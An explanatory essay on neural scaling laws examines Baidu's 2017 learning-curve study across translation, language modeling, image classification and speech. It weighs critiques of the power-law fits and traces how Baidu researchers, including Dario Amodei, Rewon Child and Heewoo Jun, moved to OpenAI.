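The first case was German-to-English translation. The team used a public dataset of 4.5 million sentence pairs from a 2016 research competition. They split the text into word pieces, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. This gave about 130 million pieces in each language, drawn from a shared vocabulary of 36,545.

The network had an encoder and a decoder, both built from LSTM layers, which are recurrent layers with gates that control what they keep and discard. The encoder read the German sentence in both directions, and the decoder produced the English translation one piece at a time. An attention layer between them let the decoder draw on different parts of the German sentence for each English piece.

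To simplify training, the team left out two techniques that the best translation systems used: averaging several networks and adding artificial training data. They kept dropout, a form of regularization that switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and set it to 20%. This was an exception to their rule, but they reported similar exponents without dropout.

The team measured the share of English word pieces that the network predicted incorrectly. They used this measure instead of the cross-entropy loss that the network minimized in training because the classical prediction of an exponent of −0.5 concerned classification error, and they wanted to match its conditions as closely as they could. For the same reason, they began with networks of fixed size. They trained each one several times from different random starting points and used the median of the lowest validation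 errors in place of the average over many runs that the theory describes, which would have taken more computation.

| Curve | Parameters | Formula | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network, 208 units per layer | 17 million | Power law plus a constant | −0.360 |
| Fixed network, 512 units per layer | 48 million | Power law plus a constant | −0.300 |
| Composite | Best size for each shard | Power law only | −0.128 |

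For the fixed networks, the constant is the plateau each one reaches when it runs out of capacity. The formula matched the measurements to within 0.6% on average, which is close, but three adjustable numbers give it considerable freedom to fit only about ten points.

Neither exponent reached −0.5. Hestness and colleagues suggested that real text may not follow the distribution the theory assumes, and that networks of this type may be unable to represent the true relation between German and English sentences. A shortage of data could be another reason. In simulations by Müller and colleagues, the classical law appeared only at well over ten examples per parameter, but even with the full dataset, the smaller translation network had about eight English word pieces per parameter and the larger one fewer than three.

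### Why the composite curve is shallower

A company that doubles its data would normally train a bigger model too, and the composite curve describes this situation. It plots the best model's result on each shard, so it runs along the lower edge of all the fixed-size curves. Hestness and colleagues found that it followed a power law over a longer range than the curve for either fixed network, but with a much shallower slope.

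A simple formula, which is not in their paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose a network with p parameters, trained on m examples, has an error of

error = A × p^(−a) + B × (p/m)^b

The first term is the error at which the network plateaus, which is lower for larger networks. The second is the extra error from fitting p parameters to only m examples, which rises with network size and falls with more data. For any fixed p, the formula is a power law in m with exponent −b, plus a constant.

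Now choose the best p for each m. A network that is too small has a high plateau, and one that is too large overfits. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

best p ∝ m^(b/(a + b))

lowest error ∝ m^(−ab/(a + b))

Since a/(a + b) is less than 1, the composite curve is always shallower than the fixed-size curves. With more data, the best network is larger, and some of the new data is used to set its extra parameters. If b is 0.33, midway between Baidu's two fixed-network exponents, and a is 0.21, the composite exponent is −0.128, the value Baidu measured. The formula then predicts that the best model's size grows as m^0.61, which is fairly close to the 0.68 in the 2019 paper for such a crude formula.

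Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, also found that the exponent depends on whether data or model size limits performance. When a fixed network has far more data than it can use, the gap between its error and the plateau shrinks as 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, whatever the task. When the network is much larger than its dataset, the exponent depends on the data, because the network fills in the gaps between training examples. If the examples vary in ten independent ways, halving the distance between neighbors takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as many examples, so the error falls slowly.

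The fixed-network exponents describe only the error above the plateau, whereas the composite exponent, −0.128, describes the whole error. Hestness and colleagues nevertheless compared them directly, remarking that the composite one was "even smaller". When the plateau accounts for half of a network's error, an exponent of −0.33 appears on logarithmic axes as a slope of only about −0.17. A fair comparison would use the same formula for both, with or without a constant.

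### The missing floor

Hestness and colleagues left the constant out of the composite formula because they believed none of their real tasks had come near irreducible error, the only floor left once larger models remove the plateau that comes from limited capacity. They had observed that floor only in toy problems.

In translation, however, that floor cannot be zero, because a German sentence usually has several good English versions and even a perfect translator could not guess every word that another translator chose. This does not establish how high the floor is.

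The 2019 paper gives the full formula for the composite curve as error = 3.06 × m^(−0.128), where m is the number of English word pieces. At 130 million pieces, the error is 28%. The paper extends the line, with no floor, to 12% and concludes that reaching that error would take 750 times as much data and a model 90 times as large.

If the floor is instead 10%, a power law with an exponent of −0.176 can match Baidu's line at both 1.3 million and 130 million word pieces, where the errors are about 50% and 28%. In the middle of this hundredfold range, it differs from the straight line by only 0.6 percentage points, which would be hard to see on a plot. But it predicts an error of about 16% with 750 times as much data as the top of the range, and reaching 12% would take about 260,000 times as much. The shallow slope is part of the problem, because many formulas fit about equally well when the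 error does not even halve over the whole range.

Leaving the irreducible loss out of a power-law fit can distort the result. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reanalyzed six language models of different sizes and found that omitting this term nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. Their example concerned model size, but the same arithmetic applies to dataset size.

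Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) tested forecasts from fitted curves in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. For one image classifier, exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fit the available results almost equally well when the floor could vary. The best fit was −0.24, but −0.40 best predicted results with more data. They also fitted curves for five translation networks on up to 256 million sentence pairs and predicted the loss at 512 million. A pure power law was off by roughly a fifth, and a power law with a floor by 1% to 6%. This is strong evidence against extending a straight line for a network of fixed size, but weaker evidence against Baidu's composite line, because a growing model can avoid the plateau that fixed networks reach.

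Adding a floor to the formula does not fully solve the problem, because the floor, or irreducible error, is hard to estimate from a short curve. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2026 paper on scaling laws for small models, compares several independent fits, each based on 128 training runs. The fitted curves were close to each other near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible error varied widely. Baidu's composite curve for translation had far fewer points.

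### Tuning toward the line

On the largest shards, translation errors rose above the power-law line. Hestness and colleagues saw the same drift in other fields and attributed it to the difficulty of training large models well and to the models running out of capacity. They wrote that a more exhaustive search for good settings would be needed to bring the results closer to the line. But errors would also rise above the line if they were approaching a floor, and the translation results alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

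The team had some evidence for their view from language modeling. Their word-level models began to drift from the power-law line at 10% of the dataset, and their character-level models at 2%. The team responded by trying more settings, and larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. The tuned word models ended up on the line or just above it, so at least part of the drift came from poor settings rather than a floor on error.

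This way of working also risks biasing the slope, because the team tuned hardest where the results missed the line and regarded reaching the line as success. The improved results are real, since trained models achieved them. But equal effort on the small shards might have lowered those errors too, which would make the slope shallower, and more effort on the large shards might have taken the errors below the line, which would make it steeper. The search for model sizes has a similar weakness. If the candidates for each shard lie close to a projected size, the best of them will tend to follow the projection.

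Rosenfeld and colleagues took the opposite approach and kept all settings fixed as data and models grew, partly to avoid "the temptation to tune". This keeps anyone from steering the results toward an expected line, and it takes much less compute. But settings that suit one size may be poor for another, which can itself bend the curve.

Hestness and colleagues also gave no rule for deciding which shards belonged to the power-law region, and they published the errors as plots rather than tables, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the fit. Such gaps are common in scaling papers. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed 51 of them in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves. They also found no agreement on how far beyond the data a fitted curve remains reliable.

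The team could have answered its question most directly by fitting the curve on the smaller shards, writing down a prediction for the largest, and only then training on that shard, with the same amount of tuning at every size. Cortes and colleagues had done something close to this with their digit recognizer in 1993, but the 2017 paper reports no such test.

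## 2017: results for language models, image classification and speech

In translation, the Baidu team had measured a composite exponent of −0.128 for one type of network. In language modeling and speech recognition, they compared several designs on the same data, so they could also check whether a better design changes the slope of the learning curve or only its height.

### Word models

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or character. Hestness and colleagues trained theirs on the Billion Word dataset, a public collection of English text, and limited the vocabulary to the 10,000 most common words to save computation. They used subsets ranging from 0.1% to 40% of the dataset and measured the average cross-entropy loss per word.

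Baidu's researchers tested two-layer and four-layer LSTMs, as well as a newer design called the recurrent highway network (RHN). An RHN processes each word in several steps, five in this case, before it reads the next. Its gates let some of the information skip steps.

All of these networks produced nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes, with almost the same slope. The paper's main text gives an exponent of −0.0656 for all of them, to within 1%, while an appendix table gives −0.066 for the LSTMs and −0.070 for the RHN. Either slope is so shallow that 400 times as much data, the whole range, lowers the loss by only about a third.

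The size of the best-fit model grew as m^0.69 for the two-layer LSTMs and the RHNs, where m is the amount of training data. The best-fit model therefore became about 60 times larger over the 400-fold range of training data. The four-layer LSTMs had a model-size exponent of 0.78 and did about 1.5% worse than the two-layer ones.

### Character models

For the character models, the team used only RHNs, with ten steps of computation per character. Their vocabulary was 98 letters, digits and symbols. The shards ran from 0.01% to 4% of the Billion Word dataset, again a 400-fold range.

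This time the team compared two training algorithms. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch. Adam also adapts the step size for each parameter. The exponent was −0.0936 with SGD and −0.0954 with Adam, and Adam's losses were about 5% lower. On such a shallow curve, lowering the loss by 5% takes about 70% more data.

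However, the best-fit models needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters with Adam as with SGD. The model-size exponents were 0.78 with SGD and 0.92 with Adam. Over a 400-fold range, those exponents would increase the ratio of model sizes by a factor of 2.3, but an increase from 8 to 11 is only a factor of about 1.4. The best model sizes evidently followed a power law less closely than the losses did.

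Hestness and colleagues concluded from the character models' steeper slope that relationships between characters take fewer additional examples to learn than relationships between words. The slope may also be steeper because the character models' shards were a tenth of the size of the word models'. With less data, the loss is further above its floor, so the floor flattens the curve less.

### Image classification

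ImageNet is a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog. Hestness and colleagues used it to train ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts that let information bypass layers. They varied the networks' depth from 10 to 200 layers and also their width, giving a range of 89,000 to 121 million parameters. The smallest training subset had one image per class and the largest had 800.

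Baidu's researchers reported top-1 error, top-5 error and cross-entropy loss for the same image classification networks. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong. Top-5 error is the share for which the right class is not among the network's five best guesses.

With fewer than about 25 images per class, the networks did little better than guessing. Their top-1 error was close to 99.9%, and their loss was at or above 6.9, the value for assigning equal probability to all 1,000 classes. With more images, top-1 error, top-5 error and loss followed power laws with exponents of −0.309, −0.488 and −0.350, respectively. The range from 25 to 800 images per class is only 32-fold, so the evidence for a power law is weaker than in language modeling.

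The best-fit ResNets grew as m^0.573, more slowly than the models in any other field, but even the smallest shards required at least 3.4 million parameters. With one image per class, that is 3,400 parameters per image.

### Speech recognition

For speech, the team reused the 11,940 hours of English recordings that Amodei and colleagues had used in 2015. They trained a version of Deep Speech 2 with four LSTM layers, in sizes from 300,000 to 193 million parameters. They also trained an attention model with an encoder and a decoder, like the translation network, in sizes from 95,000 to 156 million parameters.

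The character error rate fell with an exponent of −0.299 for Deep Speech 2 and −0.296 for the attention model. Both are steeper than the −0.22 that Amodei and colleagues had reported. The new experiment differed from the old one in three ways, any of which could have changed the slope: the team chose the best network size for each shard, left out the separate language model, and counted wrong characters instead of wrong words.

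The team also plotted learning curves for Deep Speech 2 networks of fixed size. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of speech, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. A network with 87 million parameters stayed close to the composite curve for much longer.

These plateaus suggest that limited capacity did not cause the bend in the 2015 learning curve, which came from a network of 68 million parameters. Making the network 3.5 times larger let it use five times as much speech, so the size needed for m hours of speech grows roughly as m^0.78. If that relation continues, a 68-million-parameter network would not run out of capacity until around 20,000 hours, well beyond the 12,000 that Baidu had. This is a rough estimate from two plateaus and a slightly different network.

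### How much data it takes to halve the error

Halving the measured quantity takes 2^(1/|β|) times as much data, a figure that is easier to judge than the exponent β itself.

| Task | Measure | Exponent | Fall per doubling of data | Data to halve the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Top-5 error | −0.488 | 29% | 4 times |
| Images | Cross-entropy loss | −0.350 | 22% | 7 times |
| Images | Top-1 error | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
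| Speech, both models | Character error rate | about −0.30 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translation | Word pieces wrong | −0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Characters, SGD | Cross-entropy loss | −0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Words, RHN | Cross-entropy loss | −0.070 | 5% | 20,000 times |
| Words, LSTM | Cross-entropy loss | −0.066 | 4% | 36,000 times |

The measures in the table differ too much to rank the tasks by difficulty. The three image rows come from the same networks and the same photographs, but halving the measure takes 4 to 9 times as much data, depending on the measure.

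For word models, the slope of the learning curve can depend heavily on the measure used. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. If the loss falls from 5 to 3.4 over a 400-fold increase in data, in line with Baidu's exponent, the perplexity falls from about 148 to 30. On logarithmic axes, that is an average slope of about −0.27, nearly as steep as the slope for speech.

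The largest figures in the table are also extrapolations far beyond the measurements. A dataset 36,000 times the size of the team's largest shard would contain more than 10 trillion words. The straight line cannot continue forever, because a writer can usually continue a sentence in several ways, which puts a floor under the error in language modeling for much the same reason as in translation.

### Three regions of the curve

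Hestness and colleagues sketched a complete learning curve with three regions. In the small-data region, models can do no better than guessing. In the power-law region, each new example helps a model predict unseen ones, and the error falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes. In the irreducible-error region, the curve flattens at an error that more data cannot reduce.

The team saw the power-law region in all four fields but the small-data region only in image classification. A language model can beat uniform guessing after training on very little text, just by learning that "the" is a common word, and even the smallest training shard for the word models held close to a million words. The team expected an irreducible-error region for real tasks but did not observe it.

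Later work on images has filled in both ends of the sketch. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), at Google, trained image models of up to two billion parameters on up to three billion images and then tested them on ImageNet. They plotted error against compute, not data. Over more than two orders of magnitude the best results followed a power law, but the curve flattened at both ends. They fitted it with the formula

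error = a × (C + d)^(−b) + c

where C is compute. The constant d keeps the error finite when compute approaches zero, and c is the floor. On ImageNet, at least, a real task does seem to have a floor that large models can approach.

The change from guessing to a power law can also be gradual. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, studied networks trained on other images and then given a few examples of each new class. On logarithmic axes, the error followed a curve and then a straight line. In one example, fitting a power law to the first few images per class gave an estimate of 12 times as much data as the task needed. Jain and colleagues replaced the power law with a formula that joins a curved piece to a straight one, which reduced the average prediction error by 37% across 16 classification datasets.

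### A lower curve with the same slope

Hestness and colleagues claimed in their 2017 paper that a better architecture lowers the learning curve without making it steeper. In the discussion they wrote that better designs "might not improve" the exponent, but in the conclusion they dropped the hedge and wrote that changes of architecture and optimizer "only shift" the curves.

Their evidence consists of a few comparisons within language modeling and speech. The slopes nearly match for LSTMs and RHNs, which process text differently, and for Deep Speech 2 and the attention model, which process sound differently. SGD and Adam also gave nearly equal slopes. But all the networks in these comparisons were recurrent, and the team tested only one family of designs for images and one for translation.

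The appendix gives exponents of −0.066 and −0.070 for the two kinds of word model. Over the 400-fold range of data, that difference would move the losses apart by only 2.4%. This is still more than the 1.5% gap between the two-layer and four-layer LSTMs, which the team treated as a difference in offset. If both lines continued beyond that range, the difference would matter more, because the model with the exponent of −0.066 would need 36,000 times as much data to halve its loss and the other would need 20,000 times as much.

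Even if the claim is right, architecture matters a lot, especially where the slope is shallow. At the word models' exponent, a design that lowers the loss by 10% helps as much as training on five times as much data, while in speech a 10% lower error is equivalent to only 1.4 times as much data.

Hestness and colleagues thought that changing the slope of the learning curve would bring much larger gains. They suggested trying to do this by filtering the training data or generating artificial examples, but had found no method that worked.

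### Models that grow more slowly than their data

The Baidu team's other main claim is that the best-fit model grows more slowly than the training set. All the model-size exponents they reported lie between 0.57 and 0.92. This agrees with the range of 0.5 to 1 that they expected from their reading of earlier theory. It also agrees with the exponent of about 0.72 that they estimated from Banko and Brill's 2001 results. With an exponent of 0.69, doubling the data calls for a model about 1.6 times as large.

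The exponents for model size are less certain than those for error. Near the best size, a somewhat larger or smaller network usually does almost as well, so random variation in training can change which size comes out best. The exponents also depend on the training procedure. Hestness and colleagues had removed most regularization, which made large networks more likely to overfit small shards. With regularization, larger networks might have done best on the small shards, and the best size would then have grown even more slowly.

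### What might set the slope

In 2017, no one could explain why the exponents were shallow. Hestness and colleagues could say only that the exponent probably depended on the structure of the problem.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives the first theory that predicts the exponent for language models from measurements of the text itself. The connection between two words weakens with distance, and the theory assumes its strength falls as n^(−c), where n is the number of words between them. A training set of m words gives an estimate of this connection with noise of about 1/√m. A model can use a word only if the connection stands out from the noise, so the context it can use grows with the training set, to roughly n = m^(1/(2c)) words.

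The loss also depends on how much the context helps predict the next word. Suppose the uncertainty about that word, above its floor, falls as n^(−u) when the previous n words are known. Substituting the usable distance for n gives a loss above the floor that falls as m^(−u/(2c)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured u = 0.325 and c = 0.88 for a collection of simple children's stories, which gives a predicted exponent of −0.185. The predicted exponent for a set of Wikipedia articles was −0.141. The learning curves of networks they trained on both collections agreed with the predictions within the margins of error. They have tested the theory only where the usable context is a few tens of words, and not on Baidu's models. Baidu's exponents also describe the whole loss, including any floor. But the theory supports the Baidu team's suspicion that the data determines the slope, and it implies that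 different deep networks can have the same slope.

### Google's 300 million images

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues at Google published *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) five months before the Baidu paper. It gives a learning curve for images, based on a much larger dataset and described with a different formula. The dataset had 300 million web images, which an algorithm had sorted into 18,291 categories, with about 20% of the labels wrong. The team trained a 101-layer ResNet on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set. They then trained each network further on object detection (finding and naming the objects in a picture) and scored it by mean average precision, for which a perfect detector gets 100.

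Sun and colleagues at Google reported that performance "increases logarithmically" with the amount of data, so every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. Sun's slides on the work, *Learning from Web-scale Image Data For Visual Recognition*, report no sign of saturation at 300 million images. Hestness and colleagues found the logarithmic conclusion curious because their own image results followed a power law.

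A logarithmic curve for the score and a power law for its shortfall from 100 hardly differ over the range that Google measured. The score was 31.9 with 30 million images and 36.8 with 300 million, and either curve can pass through both points. The shortfall drops from 68.1 to 63.2, so the power law has an exponent of −0.032.

| Training images | Score on the logarithmic curve | Score on the power law |
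|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 30 million | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| 100 million | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| 300 million | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| 3 billion | 41.7 | 41.3 |
| 3 trillion | 56.4 | 53.1 |

A power law is hard to distinguish from a straight line in the logarithm of the data size unless the error falls by a large fraction. If the data grows by a factor x, a power law multiplies the error by x^β, which equals e^(β ln x). When β ln x is small, this is close to 1 + β ln x, a straight line in ln x. Here a tenfold increase in data makes β ln x about −0.075, and the next term in the series is only 0.003.

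The same test shows how clearly Baidu's own curves rule out a logarithm. For top-1 error on ImageNet, a logarithmic curve through the two ends of the power-law region would differ from the power law by about 15% in the middle, which is easy to see. For the word models, the difference would be about 2%, even over a 400-fold range.

The Google curve also does not reliably show the true slope, because the networks trained for only four passes through each subset, so those with smaller subsets received fewer updates. A network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images for 150 passes scored 34.5, compared with 31.9 for four passes through 30 million web images. ImageNet's labels are cleaner and its training settings were different, but longer training would probably have helped the smaller web subsets too. In Google's announcement, *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Gupta (2017)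 said the results underestimated the effect of data because the team had not searched for the best settings. Training on the full set for four passes had already taken 50 GPUs about two months.

Google's results do agree with Baidu's on model size. Replacing ImageNet with the 300 million images raised the detection score by about 3 points for a ResNet with 152 layers but by less than 2 for one with 50. Sun and colleagues suggested that gains in an earlier study had leveled off at 100 million images partly because its networks were too small.

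### Proposed uses

Hestness and colleagues wanted engineers to use learning curves in their daily work, including for debugging. If a model's error rises above the power-law line as its training data grows, something may be wrong with its settings, as the team had found with their own language models.

The Baidu researchers proposed testing new architectures on small datasets. If all designs share a slope, the best one on a small subset will still be the best on the full set, and a small test takes far less computation. They warned that the subset must be large enough to reach the power-law region, and they had no method for telling when it is. A badly initialized model can remain at the level of guessing even with enough data. Small differences in slope could also change the ranking. A word model with an exponent of −0.070 that starts out 2% behind one with −0.066 would overtake it after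 about 150 times more data. The ranking of Banko and Brill's learners had changed in this way.

Hardware designers could use the curves to judge when a faster but less accurate method of calculation is worthwhile. For example, a chip might double training speed but raise the error by 10%. If computation grows in proportion to both data and model size, the chip could train a suitably larger model on about 1.5 times as much data in the same time. On ImageNet, that would lower top-1 error by 13%, more than offsetting the increase. For word models, it would lower the loss by less than 3%, so the chip would be a bad choice. In the summary of a conference talk, *Your deep learning applications want scale*, Hestness (2018) added that training time stays roughly constant as models grow, because larger models need fewer steps to reach the same accuracy.

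The most valuable use would be planning how much data to collect. This requires using the curve to estimate how much data a target error needs, and when the slope is shallow, a small mistake in the error causes a large mistake in that estimate. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, tested such planning on seven combinations of image dataset and task. They kept each network's design fixed and fitted four formulas to its scores: a power law with a constant, a logarithm, an arctangent and an algebraic root.

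On ImageNet, the network needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to results on up to 600,000 images predicted its accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6 percentage points, but they misjudged the number of images needed by 120,000 to 310,000. When fitted to results on only a tenth of ImageNet, the power law missed the accuracies on larger training sets by 24 points on average, and the arctangent missed them by only 3. Yet the arctangent gave the worst estimate of the number of images needed to reach 67%, at about 4.5 million.

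The power law, by contrast, usually underestimated how much data was needed. For the hardest ImageNet target, a company that relied on it for a single round of collection would have collected 43% of the images it needed. Mahmood and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds, refitting the curve after each one and aiming somewhat above the real target. Using this approach, with a margin tuned on a smaller dataset, a company relying on the power law, the logarithm or the algebraic root would have collected between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum amount of data.

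## 2015 to 2020: who moved from Baidu to OpenAI and what they brought

Greg Diamos, who oversaw the 2017 study, credits Dario Amodei with taking Baidu's discovery to OpenAI, the San Francisco lab that published its own scaling laws in 2020. Amodei "really got it", Diamos told Nutanix, and "went on to put it into GPT-2", OpenAI's 2019 language model. But Amodei left Baidu about two years before the 2017 study appeared, so he can't have taken its results with him. Author lists and company announcements show that a few people moved from Baidu to OpenAI, but it is harder to show that they brought a belief in scale, and harder still that they brought a method of measuring it.

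### When Amodei moved

Amodei joined Baidu in November 2014, but accounts differ on when he left and when he reached OpenAI. According to a Chinese press profile, Huxiu's *百度最狠前员工* (roughly "Baidu's fiercest former employee", 2026), he left at the end of 2015. Big Technology reports that he then spent ten months at Google. Amodei called it a year in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation with an investor.

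OpenAI's *Team update August* introduced Dario Amodei as a new colleague in August 2016, describing him as a lead author of Deep Speech 2 who had come from Google Brain. OpenAI (2020) announced that he was leaving after "nearly five years", though in the same announcement Sam Altman, the chief executive, thanked him for four and a half years.

Altman's figure is better because it implies a start in the middle of 2016, whereas "nearly five years" would put him at OpenAI around the beginning of that year and leave almost no time for Google. The remaining dates still conflict slightly. To spend ten full months at Google before an announcement in August, he would have had to leave Baidu by October 2015. If he stayed at Baidu until December, he had at most eight months at Google. Either way, he spent about a year at Baidu and arrived at OpenAI in the summer of 2016.

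Amodei could have joined OpenAI sooner. Big Technology reports that Elon Musk invited him to a dinner in Menlo Park with Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who went on to found OpenAI with Musk, but that Amodei was unsure about the new organization. The same profile describes Baidu's lab as crumbling at that point, with turf battles inside the company and interference from China. The decline must have been gradual, because the lab ran its largest scaling experiments after he left.

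### Rewon Child and Heewoo Jun

Two more researchers went from the Baidu lab to OpenAI and worked on scaling laws there. One was Rewon Child, whose publication list in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Rewon Child*) starts with four speech papers written with Baidu colleagues in 2016 and 2017. Joel Hestness, lead author on the 2017 study, co-wrote one of them, on small networks that detect a spoken keyword. Patent Leaderboard's *Rewon Child* lists a Baidu patent on the same work. By April 2019 Child was publishing with OpenAI researchers on Sparse Transformers, a variant of the Transformer network design used in most later language models. In January 2020 he and nine co-authors published OpenAI's scaling-law paper.

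Child's work at Baidu was close to the 2017 study, but he did not co-author it. On his personal web page, *Rewon Child*, he describes his aim as "unsupervised learning that scales" and lists his work at OpenAI and later employers, but not his time at Baidu.

Heewoo Jun is a more direct link. He co-wrote the 2017 study with eight others, and a Heewoo Jun is also one of 19 authors on OpenAI's October 2020 paper, which extended the scaling laws to images, video and mathematics. The two are very probably the same person. dblp's *Heewoo Jun* lists them as one, and although a bibliography can merge two people who share a name, other records agree. Patent Leaderboard's *Heewoo Jun* lists three Baidu patents and one OpenAI patent under a single inventor, whose co-inventors match Jun's co-authors at each company. Child also wrote papers with a Heewoo Jun at Baidu in 2017 and at OpenAI in 2020.

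Jun stayed at Baidu much longer than Amodei. He was still publishing with Diamos on large language models in October 2018, and his first papers with OpenAI colleagues date from 2020.

None of the 2017 study's nine authors worked on OpenAI's scaling-law paper of January 2020, although two of that paper's ten authors, Amodei and Child, had worked at Baidu. Jun is the only one of the nine who co-wrote any OpenAI scaling-law paper.

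Most of the others who went on to work on large models did so outside OpenAI. Sharan Narang is the second author of the paper on PaLM, a large language model from Google. Mostofa Patwary, who co-wrote the 2017 study, and Bryan Catanzaro, the lab's early GPU expert, worked on Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters built by Nvidia and Microsoft. Child contributed to both models after leaving OpenAI. Erich Elsen, who co-wrote Deep Speech 2, worked on DeepMind's 2022 study of how to divide compute between model size and data. Hestness helped train a family of language models at Cerebras, a chip company. Diamos helped found MLPerf, a standard test of how fast computers train and run neural networks, according to MWC Barcelona's speaker biography, *Greg Diamos*. He also co-founded Lamini, an AI company.

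### What OpenAI measured before 2020

In May 2018 Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of the rapid growth in the computation used to train AI systems. That December, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) published *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, a more technical study of batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each update of its parameters.

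The size of each update depends on the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss changes as each parameter changes. A batch gives only an estimate of the gradient over all the data. Larger batches give better estimates, so training takes fewer steps, and engineers can split each batch across many chips. Beyond a certain batch size, the estimate is already good and adding examples mostly wastes computation. Researchers had usually found that size by trial and error. Some image classifiers could use batches of tens of thousands, while OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 used more than a million observations at a time.

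McCandlish and colleagues proposed to predict it from a ratio that they called the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form it is

noise scale = (variance of the gradient between single examples, summed over all parameters) / (squared length of the true gradient)

Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the variance by B. When B equals the noise scale, the error in the estimated gradient is therefore about as large as the gradient itself. If each step has the best possible length, the progress it makes is

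progress = greatest possible progress / (1 + noise scale / B)

A batch equal to the noise scale makes half the greatest possible progress per step. A batch ten times larger makes 91%, so ten times the computation produces less than twice the progress. The simple ratio assumes that the loss has the same curvature in every direction, which McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged is unrealistic. However, measuring the ratio during an ordinary training run adds almost no computation.

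For a whole training run they derived a trade-off between the number of steps, S, and the number of examples processed, E:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest steps needed to reach a given performance with huge batches, and E_min is the fewest examples needed to reach it with tiny ones. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. If a network needs at least 10,000 steps and 10 million examples, its critical batch size is 1,000. Training at that size takes 20,000 steps and 20 million examples, twice the minimum of each.

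To test the prediction, the team trained networks at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate separately for each size, and fitted the trade-off to the results. These are some of the values they reported, averaged over training:

| Task | Critical batch size, from full runs | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing images of house numbers | 40 images | 2 |
| Classifying handwritten digits | 200 images | 900 |
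| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 15,000 images | 30,000 |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | 100,000 word pieces | 150,000 |
| Dota 2, one player against one | 3 million frames | 300,000 |

The prediction is off by a factor of 20 in the first row and 10 in the last. It is still useful, because the critical batch sizes in the table differ by a factor of 75,000.

Like Baidu's researchers, McCandlish and colleagues took a quantity that engineers had set by trial and error, measured it in several unrelated fields, and looked for one simple formula that held in all of them. They also used the same text collection as Baidu's language models and varied the size of the network. At equal loss, the noise scale was about the same for LSTMs with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units.

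But they did not measure learning curves. They asked how quickly a network could reach a given loss, usually on its training data.

The paper does show that OpenAI's researchers knew Baidu's work. McCandlish and colleagues wrote that a "big-picture motivation" was to understand how learning scales with computation and data, and cited the 2017 study as having addressed that question. They also thanked Hestness and Jun for comments on drafts, so at least two of the nine Baidu authors were in touch with the group a year before its scaling-law paper. The Dota team, which supplied the game measurements, included Jonathan Raiman, another Deep Speech 2 author. However, McCandlish and colleagues thanked Paul Christiano, who had no part in either Baidu study, for the initial ideas.

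### Where Amodei's confidence came from

Amodei told Big Technology that the speech experiments "had a big impact on me, because I saw these very smooth trends". He told Lex Fridman that when he saw the first results from GPT-1, OpenAI's earliest GPT model, language struck him as the right place to apply the pattern.

Midha asked Amodei what had made him so confident that the scaling laws would hold. Amodei said it was GPT-2, in 2019, and did not mention Baidu. If a user typed in five English sentences with their French translations and then a sixth sentence in English, the model would try to translate the sixth, although it had been trained only to predict the next word. Some people noticed only how terrible the translations were, but Amodei and his colleagues thought the ability would improve as they scaled the model up.

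His interest in steady technological trends also began before his job at Baidu. He told Midha that near the end of his undergraduate degree in physics he had studied Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and had read the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He came away thinking that AI "was really going to go somewhere", but did not know how to work on it.

These accounts are compatible. At Baidu, Amodei saw a network keep improving with scale, and the GPT models gave him a reason to expect the same of language. He now runs Anthropic, a company built on scaling, so his memory of how early he was convinced may not be fully reliable.

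His actions are better evidence. In announcing his departure, OpenAI said he had set its research direction with Sutskever and worked on both GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Big Technology, OpenAI gave the GPT-3 project, which he led, 50% to 60% of the company's computing power. GPT-2 was about ten times larger than its predecessor, and GPT-3 was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2. He is unlikely to have pursued that increase if he doubted that the trend would continue.

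These moves don't prove that OpenAI's belief in scale came from Baidu. Sutskever shared the decisions about research, and the Dota team was already training on very large batches in 2018. The Transformer, which made much larger language models practical, came from Google. Scott Gray, who joined OpenAI at the same time as Amodei, had been speeding up neural networks on GPUs at Nervana Systems, and he also co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper. OpenAI would probably have built larger language models without anyone from Baidu, though perhaps later or with a smaller share of its computing power.

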